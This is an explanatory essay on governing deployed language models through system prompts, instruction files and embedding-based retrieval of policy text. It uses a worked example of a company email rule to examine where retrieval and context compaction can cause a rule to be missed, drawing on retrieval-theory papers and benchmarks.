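# Governing Language Models Through Context and Embedding Search: The Assumptions and Why Critics Say They Fail

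## How prompts and embedding search are used to govern a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment based on the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. Businesses build these models into products that answer customers, write software and handle office correspondence. Many of these products can also send emails, change files and update records. Organisations that run them need them to follow certain rules, and governance here means steering and restricting what a deployed system does. A common method is to write the rules in ordinary language and include them in the model's input. Some of the rule text goes into every input. The rest stays in a document store until a search program scores it as relevant to the current request, usually by comparing texts through lists of numbers called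 embeddings.

### The parts of a deployed system

Models process text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. A printed page is roughly 800 tokens. The context window is the limited span of tokens that a model can read when it produces its next output. According to *Context windows*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, this window must fit the developer's instructions, every message in the conversation, including any documents and tool results, the descriptions of the available tools, and the answer itself. Anthropic's recent models have a window of one million tokens, or about 1,250 pages, and its other models have a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 250 pages.

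Text outside the context window can still affect a model's output if the model was trained on it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system can hold information: the model's weights, which are numbers set in training and fixed during ordinary use; the context window; and external stores such as logs, user profiles and document collections. A company's private rule about email is almost never in the weights. It is an in-context rule, which the model can use only if a person or a piece of software has put its text into the window.

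Text meant to govern a model usually goes in the system prompt, which holds instructions from the developer or operator. It comes before the conversation and is meant to take priority over the user's requests. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system instruction to avoid content about real public figures, followed by a user who wants a homework essay on Taylor Swift. If the model gives the instruction priority, it should refuse. Developers train models to rank instructions this way, and the full order of authority has more levels than these two.

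The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the memory. The model itself produces only text. When a product sends an email, the model writes a tool call, which is a passage in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness recognises the format, carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next round.

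An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. By default the list has 1,536 entries for the smaller of the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* and 3,072 for the larger. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows, *a* and *b*, point the same way:

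cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the numerator needs to be calculated. For example, with two entries instead of 1,536, the arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of only 0.6.

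Embedding search can find relevant text that keyword search misses, as an example in OpenAI's *Retrieval* shows. For the query "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap because it shares no words with the query, but it scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on keyword overlap and 28% on cosine similarity.

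In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses this search to find the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the request, and adds them to the context before the model answers. OpenAI's service splits each file into chunks of 800 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400, and embeds each chunk. A query returns at most ten results by default, and the developer can raise that limit to 50. The developer can also set a minimum score, restrict the search by attributes such as date or region, and combine embeddings with keyword matching. A system doesn't have to search on every request. OpenAI also offers file search as a tool, which it says runs when the model decides to use it.

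Persistent memory works similarly. Since the weights do not change in use, a product that appears to remember last week's conversation has saved notes in an external store and reloads them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps such notes in plain text files. According to Anthropic's documentation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever limit comes first, into the context at the start of every conversation. The detailed notes stay on disk until the model opens them.

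### One rule, from the policy store to the email

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search shared files and send email. The company's information policy says, "Never email company documents to anyone outside the company." This is a soft rule, meaning an organisation's own prohibition of something the model would otherwise do. Emailing a price list is not suspicious, and the same model would be right to do it at another firm. An employee asks the assistant to send the autumn price list to Dana Reyes at Northfield, a customer.

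Somebody uploaded the policy to the document store long before that request. A 40-page policy would contain about 32,000 tokens, and the default chunk size and overlap would split it into roughly 80 chunks. The sentence about email falls into one or two of these, along with the surrounding text, and each chunk has a single embedding for all of its contents.

When the request arrives, the harness embeds it and compares it with every chunk in the store. The rule is about documents and outsiders, but the employee wrote about a price list, a person and a customer. The rule is retrieved only if its chunk ranks high enough among the other chunks, which include old price lists, correspondence with Northfield and every other policy the company has uploaded.

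The harness then builds the model's input from the system prompt, a description of the email tool, any saved notes about this employee, the retrieved chunks, the conversation so far and the new request. In a long session, the harness may already have replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction.

The model then writes its continuation, which may be a refusal that cites the policy, a question to the employee about whether Northfield counts as outside, or a tool call with Dana's address and the price list attached. The rule affects the outcome only by changing the probabilities of the words that follow. With its text in the context, a refusal should become more likely and the tool call less likely. If the model writes the tool call anyway, the harness will run it and the price list will leave the company, unless a policy engine (software outside the model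 that checks each proposed action against rules) blocks it.

The company could also have put the sentence in the system prompt. The model would then receive it with every request, without a search, but it would take up space even in conversations that have nothing to do with email. That space is negligible for one sentence, but a few hundred pages of policy would take up enough to matter, so large organisations use search.

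The assistant is invented, but commercial products have the same parts. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on the emails, files, chats and meetings that an employee already works with, and finds relevant material through an index that represents content as vectors, the lists of numbers described above. A customer can build a more specialised agent on top of it. Microsoft's *Custom knowledge* explains that the builder writes instructions for the agent's behaviour and selects the data sources it may use. Microsoft's *How declarative agents work* also describes actions that read and update data in outside systems. Such a product has two kinds of control. Software checks the role-based permissions that limit access to the company's data, as Microsoft notes for its index, while the builder's instructions go to the model as text.

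### What organisations govern this way

Operators use system prompts to assign the model a role, limit its subject matter, fix the format of its answers and set procedures for using tools. Neumann and colleagues report that most of the companies that build the underlying models keep their own system prompts confidential, though some publish them. An application's output can therefore reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom has seen everything the others wrote.

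Software teams have gone furthest in writing their rules into files. A coding agent, a model that edits and runs programs, looks for a file with an agreed name in the project folder and reads it before starting work. The samples in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* include preferences, such as which package manager to use, and restrictions, such as never rotating a payments service's API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) without notifying the security channel. OpenAI's agent, Codex, combines the user's global file with the project's files, from the top folder down. More specific files take precedence because they come later in the combined text. Codex stops adding files once they reach 32 kibibytes in total, unless the user raises the limit. Some vendors' agents also read files written for other agents. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md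 custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files its agent accepts.

Anthropic lets an organisation install a central instruction file on all its developers' machines, for purposes such as security policies and compliance requirements. Developers can use a setting to exclude other instruction files, but not this one. Smaller rules can be loaded only when they are needed. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes a rule for one part of a codebase that enters the context only when the model handles a file whose path matches a stated pattern. A longer procedure can be written as a "skill". The model at first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and the full text loads when the user calls the skill or the model matches it to the task. Anyone can check whether a path matches a pattern, but loading a skill, like retrieving a rule by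 embedding search, depends on a correct judgement that it is relevant.

Office policies, handbooks and precedents seldom have a file path to match, so search selects most of what the model sees. The blog essay *Context Engineering Is Governance at Inference Time* describes an agent answering a routine compliance question. The agent can reach the current policy, a superseded version on a shared drive, a departmental procedure that contradicts both, and an email from a long-serving administrator about how the office really handles such cases. Whoever configures the index and its ranking decides which of these the model sees, and so which of them counts. The essay reasonably treats this as a decision about authority, even when it looks like a technical setting.

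Saved preferences also govern the model through its context, but less visibly. Claude Code's automatic notes cover the user's role and working habits, corrections the user has made, the state of ongoing projects and where to find outside information. The model writes these notes, and they can affect later sessions without anyone approving them, although the user can open, edit or delete them. In the running example, a note that the employee always wants Dana to have the latest price list would be in the same context window as the rule against sending it.

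Embeddings can also sort requests without fetching any text. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer classifies food reviews by embedding the labels "positive" and "negative", embedding each review, and assigning it the label with the higher cosine similarity. This requires no training on labelled examples. An operator can route requests the same way, by writing short descriptions of several kinds of request, such as questions about leave or messages to customers, and sending each incoming request to the prompt or specialised agent whose description is most similar. An operator can also build a similarity filter by blocking any text that is too similar to a set of forbidden texts.

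### The practical case for text

The alternative to an in-context rule is usually more training, which is a poor choice for a rule like the one about email. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected examples, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin advises anyone who does it to test for losses elsewhere. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't change the weights, and the operator can quickly delete it. Codex rebuilds its chain of instructions on every run, so after a team edits its instruction file, the new rule will be in the prompt the next time somebody starts the agent.

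Legibility matters as much as speed. A compliance officer who cannot interpret a model's weights can read its system prompt, object to a clause and propose another. Anthropic recommends that teams give their instruction file an owner and review changes to it as they would changes to code, which leaves a record of who altered which rule and when. Some of the studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed praise this way of working, and one calls modifying a model through its instructions "almost seamless".

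Prompts also suit rules that are local and temporary. Two companies can run the same model under opposite policies on outside email, and each can make an exception for a merger and withdraw it a month later. No developer could train a general-purpose model on all of these policies and exceptions, and most developers would never hear of them. Embedding search extends the method to policy collections that are too large for any context window or would be expensive to send with every request.

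### Seven assumptions

Academics, security researchers and engineers who build the products criticize this method for different reasons. Neumann and colleagues, who work across computing and law, examined 287 papers for their claims about system-level instructions and compared them with two policy frameworks, one American and one European. In *Context Cartography*, Wu and Gartner (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the cartography group at TU Wien, treat the context window as a bounded map of a much larger territory. They argue that somebody must deliberately manage what moves between unobserved information, stored memory and the part the model can see. Security researchers focus on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a document or web page that the model will read as it works. Anthropic, which sells a system that uses many instruction files, tells its customers that an instruction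 "is the wrong tool" for something that must never happen.

Neumann and colleagues reduce the matter to two conditions: the instructions must reveal what the system is intended to do, and writing a constraint into them must cause the system to behave accordingly. Between the written rule and the email that stays unsent, those conditions break down into seven assumptions:

1. The system finds the rule that applies.
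2. The rule is still in the context at the moment of decision.
3. The model follows the rule.
4. The model can tell who issued the rule and whether it is in force.
5. Software can recognise forbidden content by its resemblance to known examples.
6. The context holds the facts needed to apply the rule.
7. A person who reads the rule can predict the behaviour.

Not every design depends on all seven assumptions. The first does not apply to a rule in the system prompt, because such a rule does not depend on search. The fifth matters only where an operator filters by similarity. The sixth is easy to overlook because the rule in the example looks complete, but to apply it the model must know whether Dana's address belongs to an outside firm or a subsidiary, and whether the price list is an internal document or a brochure the company hands out at trade fairs. The seventh concerns the people who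 write and approve the rules, and it can fail even when the model follows the text exactly.

The retrieved version of the email rule works only if the first four assumptions and the sixth all hold. To use an invented figure, if each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 77% of the time. With the rule in the system prompt, only four are needed, and they would hold together about 81% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a long and cluttered session could plausibly strain several assumptions at once. But a company that has tested only whether the model obeys the rule when the rule is in its context has tested just one of these assumptions.

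## Whether embedding search finds the rule that applies

When an organisation keeps its rules in a document store, the model sees only the rules that the search retrieves. If the search misses the passage containing the email rule, the model answers as though the company had no such rule, and nothing in the answer shows that a rule is missing. Embedding search is good at finding texts on the same subject as a request, but a rule often applies to requests on other subjects. This mismatch is a bigger problem for policy retrieval than the mathematical limits on embeddings that researchers debated in 2025 and 2026.

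### From the policy file to the top results

Embedding search scores the request's vector against the vector of every stored passage, or chunk, and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. The query encoder is the model that embeds the request, and it is often the same model that embedded the passages. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call the stored vectors a "frozen" index in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, because the vectors don't change from one request to the next.

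The usual measure of success is recall, the share of the relevant passages that the search returns. If two clauses apply to a request and the top ten results include one of them, recall at ten is 50%.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that because a single vector represents the whole passage, a high score can reflect general relatedness but miss a local detail that determines relevance. In an 800-token policy chunk, the decisive sentence may be one of thirty.

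Embedding search can also miss a rule when the request omits the fact that makes the rule apply. Suppose the company also has this rule: "Files marked Restricted may leave the company only with the finance director's approval." The autumn price list is marked Restricted in its file properties, but the employee writes only, "Send the autumn price list to Dana Reyes at Northfield." In this example, we use invented vectors with three entries, for prices, customers and confidentiality. (The entries of real embeddings don't have such readable meanings.) The request as written has the vector (0.80, 0.60, 0). A request for "the Restricted autumn price list" has the vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.80).

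| Stored passage | Invented vector | Score for the request as written | Score when the request names the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Northfield about last year's prices | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Spring price list | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Discount policy, which tells staff to keep discounts confidential | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Rule on Restricted files | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | 0.87 |

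With *k* = 3, the request as written retrieves the letter, the old price list and the discount policy. The applicable rule ranks last. Adding a mention of the mark to the request moves the rule up to second place.

Every component worked as designed. The rule scored low because it and the request concern different things, and the employee may not have known about the mark. Raising *k* to 4 would retrieve the rule in this example, but a real store could hold hundreds of passages about prices and customers, all of which would rank ahead of it. A better embedding model might place requests to send files closer to rules about confidentiality, but it still could not detect from the employee's sentence that this file is Restricted.

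### How many dimensions a store of rules needs

A more general objection is that a vector of fixed length can't distinguish enough combinations of passages. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, gave this objection a precise form. They work at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University. Suppose that all passage and query vectors have length 1. A set of *k* passages is retrievable with margin γ if some query vector scores every passage in the set at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. If every possible set of *k* passages out of *n* is retrievable with margin γ, then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

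*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* passages that one can choose from *n*.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Take two different sets, *S* and *T*, with a passage *i* that belongs only to *S* and a passage *j* that belongs only to *T*. The query vector for *S* must score *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the query vector for *T* must score *j* above *i* by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

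(*u*_S − *u*_T) · (*v*_i − *v*_j) ≥ 4γ

where *u* stands for the query vectors and *v* for the passage vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so *v*_i − *v*_j has a length of at most 2, and the two query vectors must therefore lie at least 2γ apart. Now draw a ball of radius γ around the query vector of every set. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so the number of balls is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d*. There is one ball for each of the C(*n*, *k*) sets, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

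Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in cosine similarity, which they consider roughly standard for models in use. For 1,000 passages and *k* = 10, the bound is 23 dimensions. For a million passages, it is 425 when *k* = 100 and 3,296 when *k* = 1,000, slightly more than the 3,072 dimensions of OpenAI's larger embedding model.

These figures are minimums, and real models may need many more dimensions. To estimate how many, Weller and colleagues ran a "free embedding" experiment that involved no language. They started with random vectors for the passages and queries and adjusted them directly, by gradient descent, until every pair of passages was retrievable. They then added passages until the procedure failed. For 100 passages and *k* = 2, the bound requires 4 dimensions, but the optimisation needed more than 18. A cubic curve fitted to the breaking points suggests that 512 dimensions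 would suffice for about 500,000 passages, 1,024 for 4 million and 3,072 for 107 million. These estimates are extrapolated from small experiments and apply only to pairs.

None of this is alarming for a company's rules. The bound requires at least 23 dimensions for a store of 1,000 clauses, and OpenAI's smaller model has 1,536. That is enough, because each clause can have its own axis. A query vector pointing equally along the axes of any ten clauses then scores 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them and 0 with all the others, so the gap exceeds the required 0.2.

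The theorem also sets a stricter standard than a company needs. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten clauses from 1,000, and most of these sets will never apply together to any request. Several useless passages in the top ten matter little if the one rule that applies is there too. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical result for searches that tolerate some mistakes. They answer the objection that the standard is unrealistic by arguing that existing tests cover too few sets to reveal the problem. The QUEST benchmark, for example, has 3,357 queries with 20 relevant documents each, but its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of 20. As users combine more conditions in one query, they will need sets that no benchmark has tested.

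In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why embeddings of about 1,000 dimensions work so well on collections of millions or billions of items. They proved that if each query has *k* relevant passages in a store of *n*, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to obtain nearly the best possible margin. They also proved that a number proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary in the case Weller and colleagues studied, where every set of *k* passages must be retrievable. Because of the logarithm, the required number of dimensions rises only modestly when the store grows a thousandfold.

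Their work also changes what the figure of 425 means. When every set of *k* passages must be retrievable and *k* is small compared with *n*, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√*k*), however many dimensions the vectors have. That is about 0.16 for *k* = 10 but only 0.05 for *k* = 100. The figure of 425 assumes a margin of 0.1 for every set of 100, which no number of dimensions can achieve. At a margin of γ = 0.05, the original formula gives 335. This problem does not affect the figure of 23 for a thousand clauses.

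The free-embedding result depends heavily on how the vectors are trained. Weller and colleagues used a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) called InfoNCE. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss, they obtained a positive margin in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of passages. Five is the theoretical minimum for pairs. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2*k* + 1 dimensions always suffice if any positive margin will do, however small. But for 50,000 passages and *k* = 2, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for the five-dimensional construction is about 10⁻²⁰, which any rounding of the numbers would erase. Practical systems need larger margins, so the *k* log *n* result is the relevant reassurance for them.

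### What trained models retrieve

Even if suitable vectors exist, a trained model may not produce them. Weller and colleagues tested this with a simple search task called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles mention it. The relevant profiles all come from a group of 46 people, the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give every query a different one. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to reach 20% recall in their top 100 results. Even when the store held only the 46 relevant profiles, the models could not find every answer within their top 20 results.

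Later experiments by S and colleagues compare two small models. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B produces a single vector for each text, while GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, keeps one for every token. GTE-ModernColBERT scores a document by matching each query token with the most similar document token and adding up the similarities. The table gives recall on LIMIT, with the fine-tuned models tested on queries held back from training.

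| Model | Recall at 2 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vector, as released | 0.75% | 1.15% | 2.65% |
| Single-vector, fine-tuned on LIMIT | 12.45% | 39.7% | 100% |
| Multi-vector, as released | 27.4% | 39.45% | 59.3% |
| Multi-vector, fine-tuned on LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned single-vector model's perfect score at 100 results is less impressive than it looks, because all the answers come from the same 46 profiles. A model that had learned only to rank those 46 first, in random order, would find every answer within 50 results and have a recall of about 22% at 10 and 4% at 2. When S and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on a version of LIMIT with different, simpler attributes, its recall was zero. Fine-tuning also made it worse at general search, with recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions, falling from 63% to 38%.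 Wikum and colleagues found the same failure to generalize in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a larger model of the same family. It learned its LIMIT training queries perfectly, but its recall on new ones was 6.8%, compared with 99.8% for the multi-vector model.

The researchers disagree about the cause. When Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar profiles with other attributes, recall at 10 rose to at most 2.8%, and they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem. S and colleagues, who got much larger gains, blame the unfamiliarity of long lists of unrelated likes and a mismatch between cosine similarity and how the test defines relevance. Some of the difference probably comes from the training data, since the split that S and colleagues used lets the model see the relevant profiles in advance. On either account, the number of dimensions is not enough to explain the failures. Weller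 and colleagues' free embeddings solved the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions, but real models with 64 dimensions could not.

Wikum and colleagues separated the two possible causes on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors that a trained model had produced and used the known answers to calculate the best vector for each query. The resulting recall is a lower estimate of the highest recall any query encoder could reach with that index. This estimate was above 95% on nearly all the datasets, even with a small encoder of 768 dimensions. The actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. The document vectors were therefore usable, but the models did not place the queries near the right ones.

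The worst results came from BRIGHT, a collection of difficult questions. The documents that help to answer a BRIGHT question often share few words with it, and recognising them takes some reasoning. The same is often true of an employee's request and the rule that governs it. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had an average recall of 98% on the BRIGHT questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that part of this gap may come from their particular way of fine-tuning. They also prove that in some artificial retrieval tasks a good query encoder exists, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to find it. They describe the construction as contrived, and the proof does not show that policy search is such a task.

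### Conditions, negation and exceptions

Rules usually combine conditions. A clause may apply when the recipient is a customer, supplier or consultant, and the file is a forecast, contract or price list, and nobody has approved the transfer. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on shopping queries with this logical structure. Each query in their ANDOR benchmark lists seven to nine requirements, such as colour, material and season, with several acceptable values for each. For each query, two of the 50,000 products meet all the requirements, and many others fail only one.

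The single-vector models did badly. In the top two results, GTE-ModernColBERT found 1.8 times as many of the right products as Cohere's Embed v4, the best single-vector model in that comparison, and almost 18 times as many as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The OpenAI model had the lowest recall of the group even though it had the longest vectors, with 3,072 entries to Cohere's 1,536. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap for the open models but didn't close it. The cleanest comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce single-vector or multi-vector output from the same network. After joint fine-tuning, its multi-vector output had about twice the recall of its single-vector output in the top two results.

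Agarwal and colleagues also prove that for some queries of this form, single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of requirements, while multi-vector representations grow only polynomially. This is compatible with the reassuring result from MIT, which concerns queries with few relevant documents, because a query in the exponential construction can have an enormous number of them. The shopping data also differ from policy search. A shopping query contains the conditions and the search looks for products that meet them, whereas in policy search the stored rule contains the conditions and the request supplies some of the facts. ANDOR is therefore only indirect evidence about rules, though it shows that closeness in meaning is a poor test of whether every condition holds.

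Negation is a related weakness. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents that supported a factual claim so that they supported the opposite, changing as little else as possible. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to say that it often stays elevated. They scored both versions in about 63,000 such pairs against the same topic query. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the Qwen3 embedding model scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and the Jina model in 56%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, scored the original higher in 84%.

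The query in this test named only a topic, so neither version was the correct answer, and BM25 may have preferred the original because the edit removed a word that the query contained. Some of the pairs were also flawed. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim. Still, the embedding scores barely changed when the meaning reversed. "Staff may email price lists to customers" and "Staff may not email price lists to customers" would probably receive almost the same score. If the store contains both, perhaps because one is out of date, the search is likely to return both or choose between them almost at random.

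Some queries contain a negation, such as a request for the travel rules that do not concern flights. For these, *E-SENS* (2026) proposes splitting off the excluded part of the query, penalizing passages that match it, and ranking the results again. This requires extra computation for each query and depends on the software isolating the excluded part correctly. It is of limited help with prohibitions, because the "not" is in the stored rule rather than in the employee's request.

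LIMIT, ANDOR and the negation benchmark do not measure whether a search finds the exceptions and scope limits that go with a rule. Suppose Section 2 of the policy, on page 4, forbids emailing documents to outsiders, and page 31 says, "Section 2 does not apply to companies in which we hold a majority stake." The sentence on page 31 mentions neither email nor documents. If Northfield is such a company, a search that finds the rule may well miss the exception, and the model will wrongly refuse. If a scope statement at the head of a chapter, such as "This chapter applies to staff in Germany," ends up in a different chunk from the clauses it limits, those clauses appear to apply to everyone. Overlapping chunks help only when the two texts are close together. A cross-reference to "the recipients listed in Annex B" is useless to the model unless the search also returns Annex B.

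There is less direct evidence on legal text. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims, including claims about state traffic law, against stored sources and labels each one true, false or not covered. It was right on 80.1% of 141 test claims and wrong on 28. In 23 of the 28 errors, it wrongly answered that the sources did not cover the claim. Thirteen of those, nearly half of all the errors, followed a failed search. Even so, the same model did worse without retrieval. It was 20.6 percentage points less accurate and made 20 serious errors instead of 5.

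When a search fails, the checker can report that it found nothing, which is inconvenient but safe. An email assistant normally has no such response. If its search returns no rule, the harness adds no rule to the context, and the result looks the same as if the company allowed the email. A designer could make the assistant stop and ask whenever no policy passage scores above some threshold, but in the worked example the discount policy scored 0.86 and would have passed that check. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) warns that none of its metrics measures legal correctness, so even a good retrieval score leaves that question open.

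### Ways to find more of the rules

Keyword search is the oldest remedy, and its results vary widely. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, where the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. In *CLAIMGATE*, replacing embedding search with BM25 reduced accuracy by 14 points. The email rule would be hard to find by keyword because the employee's request shares almost no words with it. Keyword search is more useful for exact terms, such as a form number, a product code or the word "Restricted".

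In *CLAIMGATE*, hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding scores, did not differ significantly from embedding search alone. One small test can't settle whether hybrid search has the strengths of both methods, but an operator shouldn't assume a gain without measuring it on the company's own documents.

Multi-vector models have the clearest measured advantage on both LIMIT and ANDOR. They need more storage and more computation per search because every token has its own vector, although several commercial vector databases now support them. Weller and colleagues note that developers seldom use these models for tasks that require reasoning or following instructions, so their success at matching named attributes may not carry over to finding the confidentiality rule that applies to a price list.

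A reranker is a slower model that reads the request together with each candidate passage and reorders the results. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 relevant LIMIT profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, and it identified the right profiles for every query. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of those profiles in its top two results per query. A reranker could recognise that a rule about Restricted files might matter to someone sending a price list. But it can only reorder the passages that the first search returns, so if that search returns 100 passages and the rule ranks 500th, the reranker never receives it. Wikum and colleagues found that the recall of single-vector models remained below the ceiling even with 100 results.

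It also helps to make the rule compete with fewer passages. S and colleagues studied what researchers call drowning, in which a growing store buries the relevant texts under irrelevant ones that happen to score higher. They describe the risk with a single quantity:

*G* = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the relevant and irrelevant documents, and σ₋ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. The chance that an irrelevant document outscores a relevant one falls roughly exponentially with the square of *G*. Even when that chance is small, some irrelevant documents will outrank the right one if the store contains enough of them. When S and colleagues added a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific texts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings.

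An operator can use a metadata filter to restrict the search to documents with a given label, so that fewer documents are ranked against the rule. In the worked example, a search limited to policies would exclude the letter and the old price list, leaving only the discount policy and the rule on Restricted files, which would both fit in the top three. In a real document store, the rule would still be ranked against every other policy clause, and its similarity to the request would still be low.

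A filter on the confidentiality mark would address the cause of the miss. The harness can read the mark in the file's properties, regardless of how the employee words the request, and fetch every rule with the same label. Alternatively, it can add the mark to the search text, which moved the rule from fourth place to second in the example. Both methods require someone to label the rules and files correctly and keep the labels up to date.

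The most reliable way to handle a short set of rules is to load them all into the context window instead of searching for the relevant ones. Fifty one-sentence prohibitions of about 30 tokens each take up 1,500 tokens, or 0.15% of a million-token window. The whole 40-page policy, at about 32,000 tokens, would take up 3.2% of that window and 16% of a 200,000-token one. The Gemini result gives this approach some support, since the model made no mistakes when it could read every profile, but there were only 46 short profiles and the task was to match named likes. Loading everything remains impractical for a collection of thousands of pages.

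An operator can also take a middle course between these two arrangements and load rules according to the action the model might take. Anthropic's path-based rules already work in a similar way, loading when the model opens a matching file. An email assistant could load every rule about sending documents whenever the email tool is available, so that a request about Dana, Northfield or anyone else would bring up the same clauses. Search would then be needed only for reference material, such as definitions, procedures and rare exceptions. This arrangement still depends on facts that the harness can read. If nobody marked the price list as Restricted, the right rule could be in the model's context with nothing to show that it applies.

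## How rules are lost when the context is assembled or shortened

A rule can disappear from the context window before the model acts. The harness rebuilds the context for every call to the model, and in a long session the accumulated text no longer fits. If the harness cuts the email rule to make room, the model acts without it, just as if the search had missed it. Experiments from 2026 show that this often happens to rules that arrive during the conversation. Rules in the system prompt are much safer, provided the harness keeps that prompt intact when it shortens the rest.

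### What competes for the context window

The space open to competition is smaller than the advertised window. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calculates it as

*B* = *W* − *F* − *R*

where *W* is the size of the window, *F* is the fixed overhead of the system prompt, tool descriptions and current request, and *R* is the space reserved for the model's answer. The remainder, *B*, must hold everything else, including saved notes, earlier messages, tool results, retrieved passages and any rules that arrived outside the system prompt. Santos-Grueiro also defines a pressure, ρ, which is the amount of ordinary material competing for a place divided by the space left for it once the rules have theirs.

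Suppose a 200,000-token window has 24,000 tokens of overhead, 16,000 reserved for the answer and 10,000 reserved for rules. That leaves 150,000 for ordinary material. If a session has gathered 225,000 tokens of emails, files and search results, the pressure is 225,000/150,000, or 1.5, and the harness must cut at least a third of that material. Many harnesses don't reserve space for rules. They treat a rule stated in the conversation like any other old message and may drop it when space runs short.

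When the harness shortens the context, it may drop a rule entirely, which Santos-Grueiro calls eviction. A summary may also weaken a rule, for instance by turning "Never email company documents to anyone outside the company" into "Take care with outside emails". Or it may keep the rule's wording but lose what the rule refers to. If an employee says "Don't send this one to Northfield" about the autumn price list, and the summary does not record which file "this one" was, the model may later apply the instruction to a different file.

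### Ways of shortening a history

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that once a harness has compacted a history, it sends only the shortened version in later steps, so the discarded information no longer reaches the model. Most coding agents compact by summarising. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the history approaches a set limit, typically 90–95% of the window, the harness asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise the work so far. The harness then opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The summary prompt in the paper's experiments asked what the agent had done, which files it was changing, what came next, and which user requests and constraints should persist.

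*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in its tests, these summaries shortened histories of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Typical summaries were 350 to 860 tokens long, hardly longer than summaries of histories a tenth the length. A longer session therefore leaves less room in the summary for each instruction.

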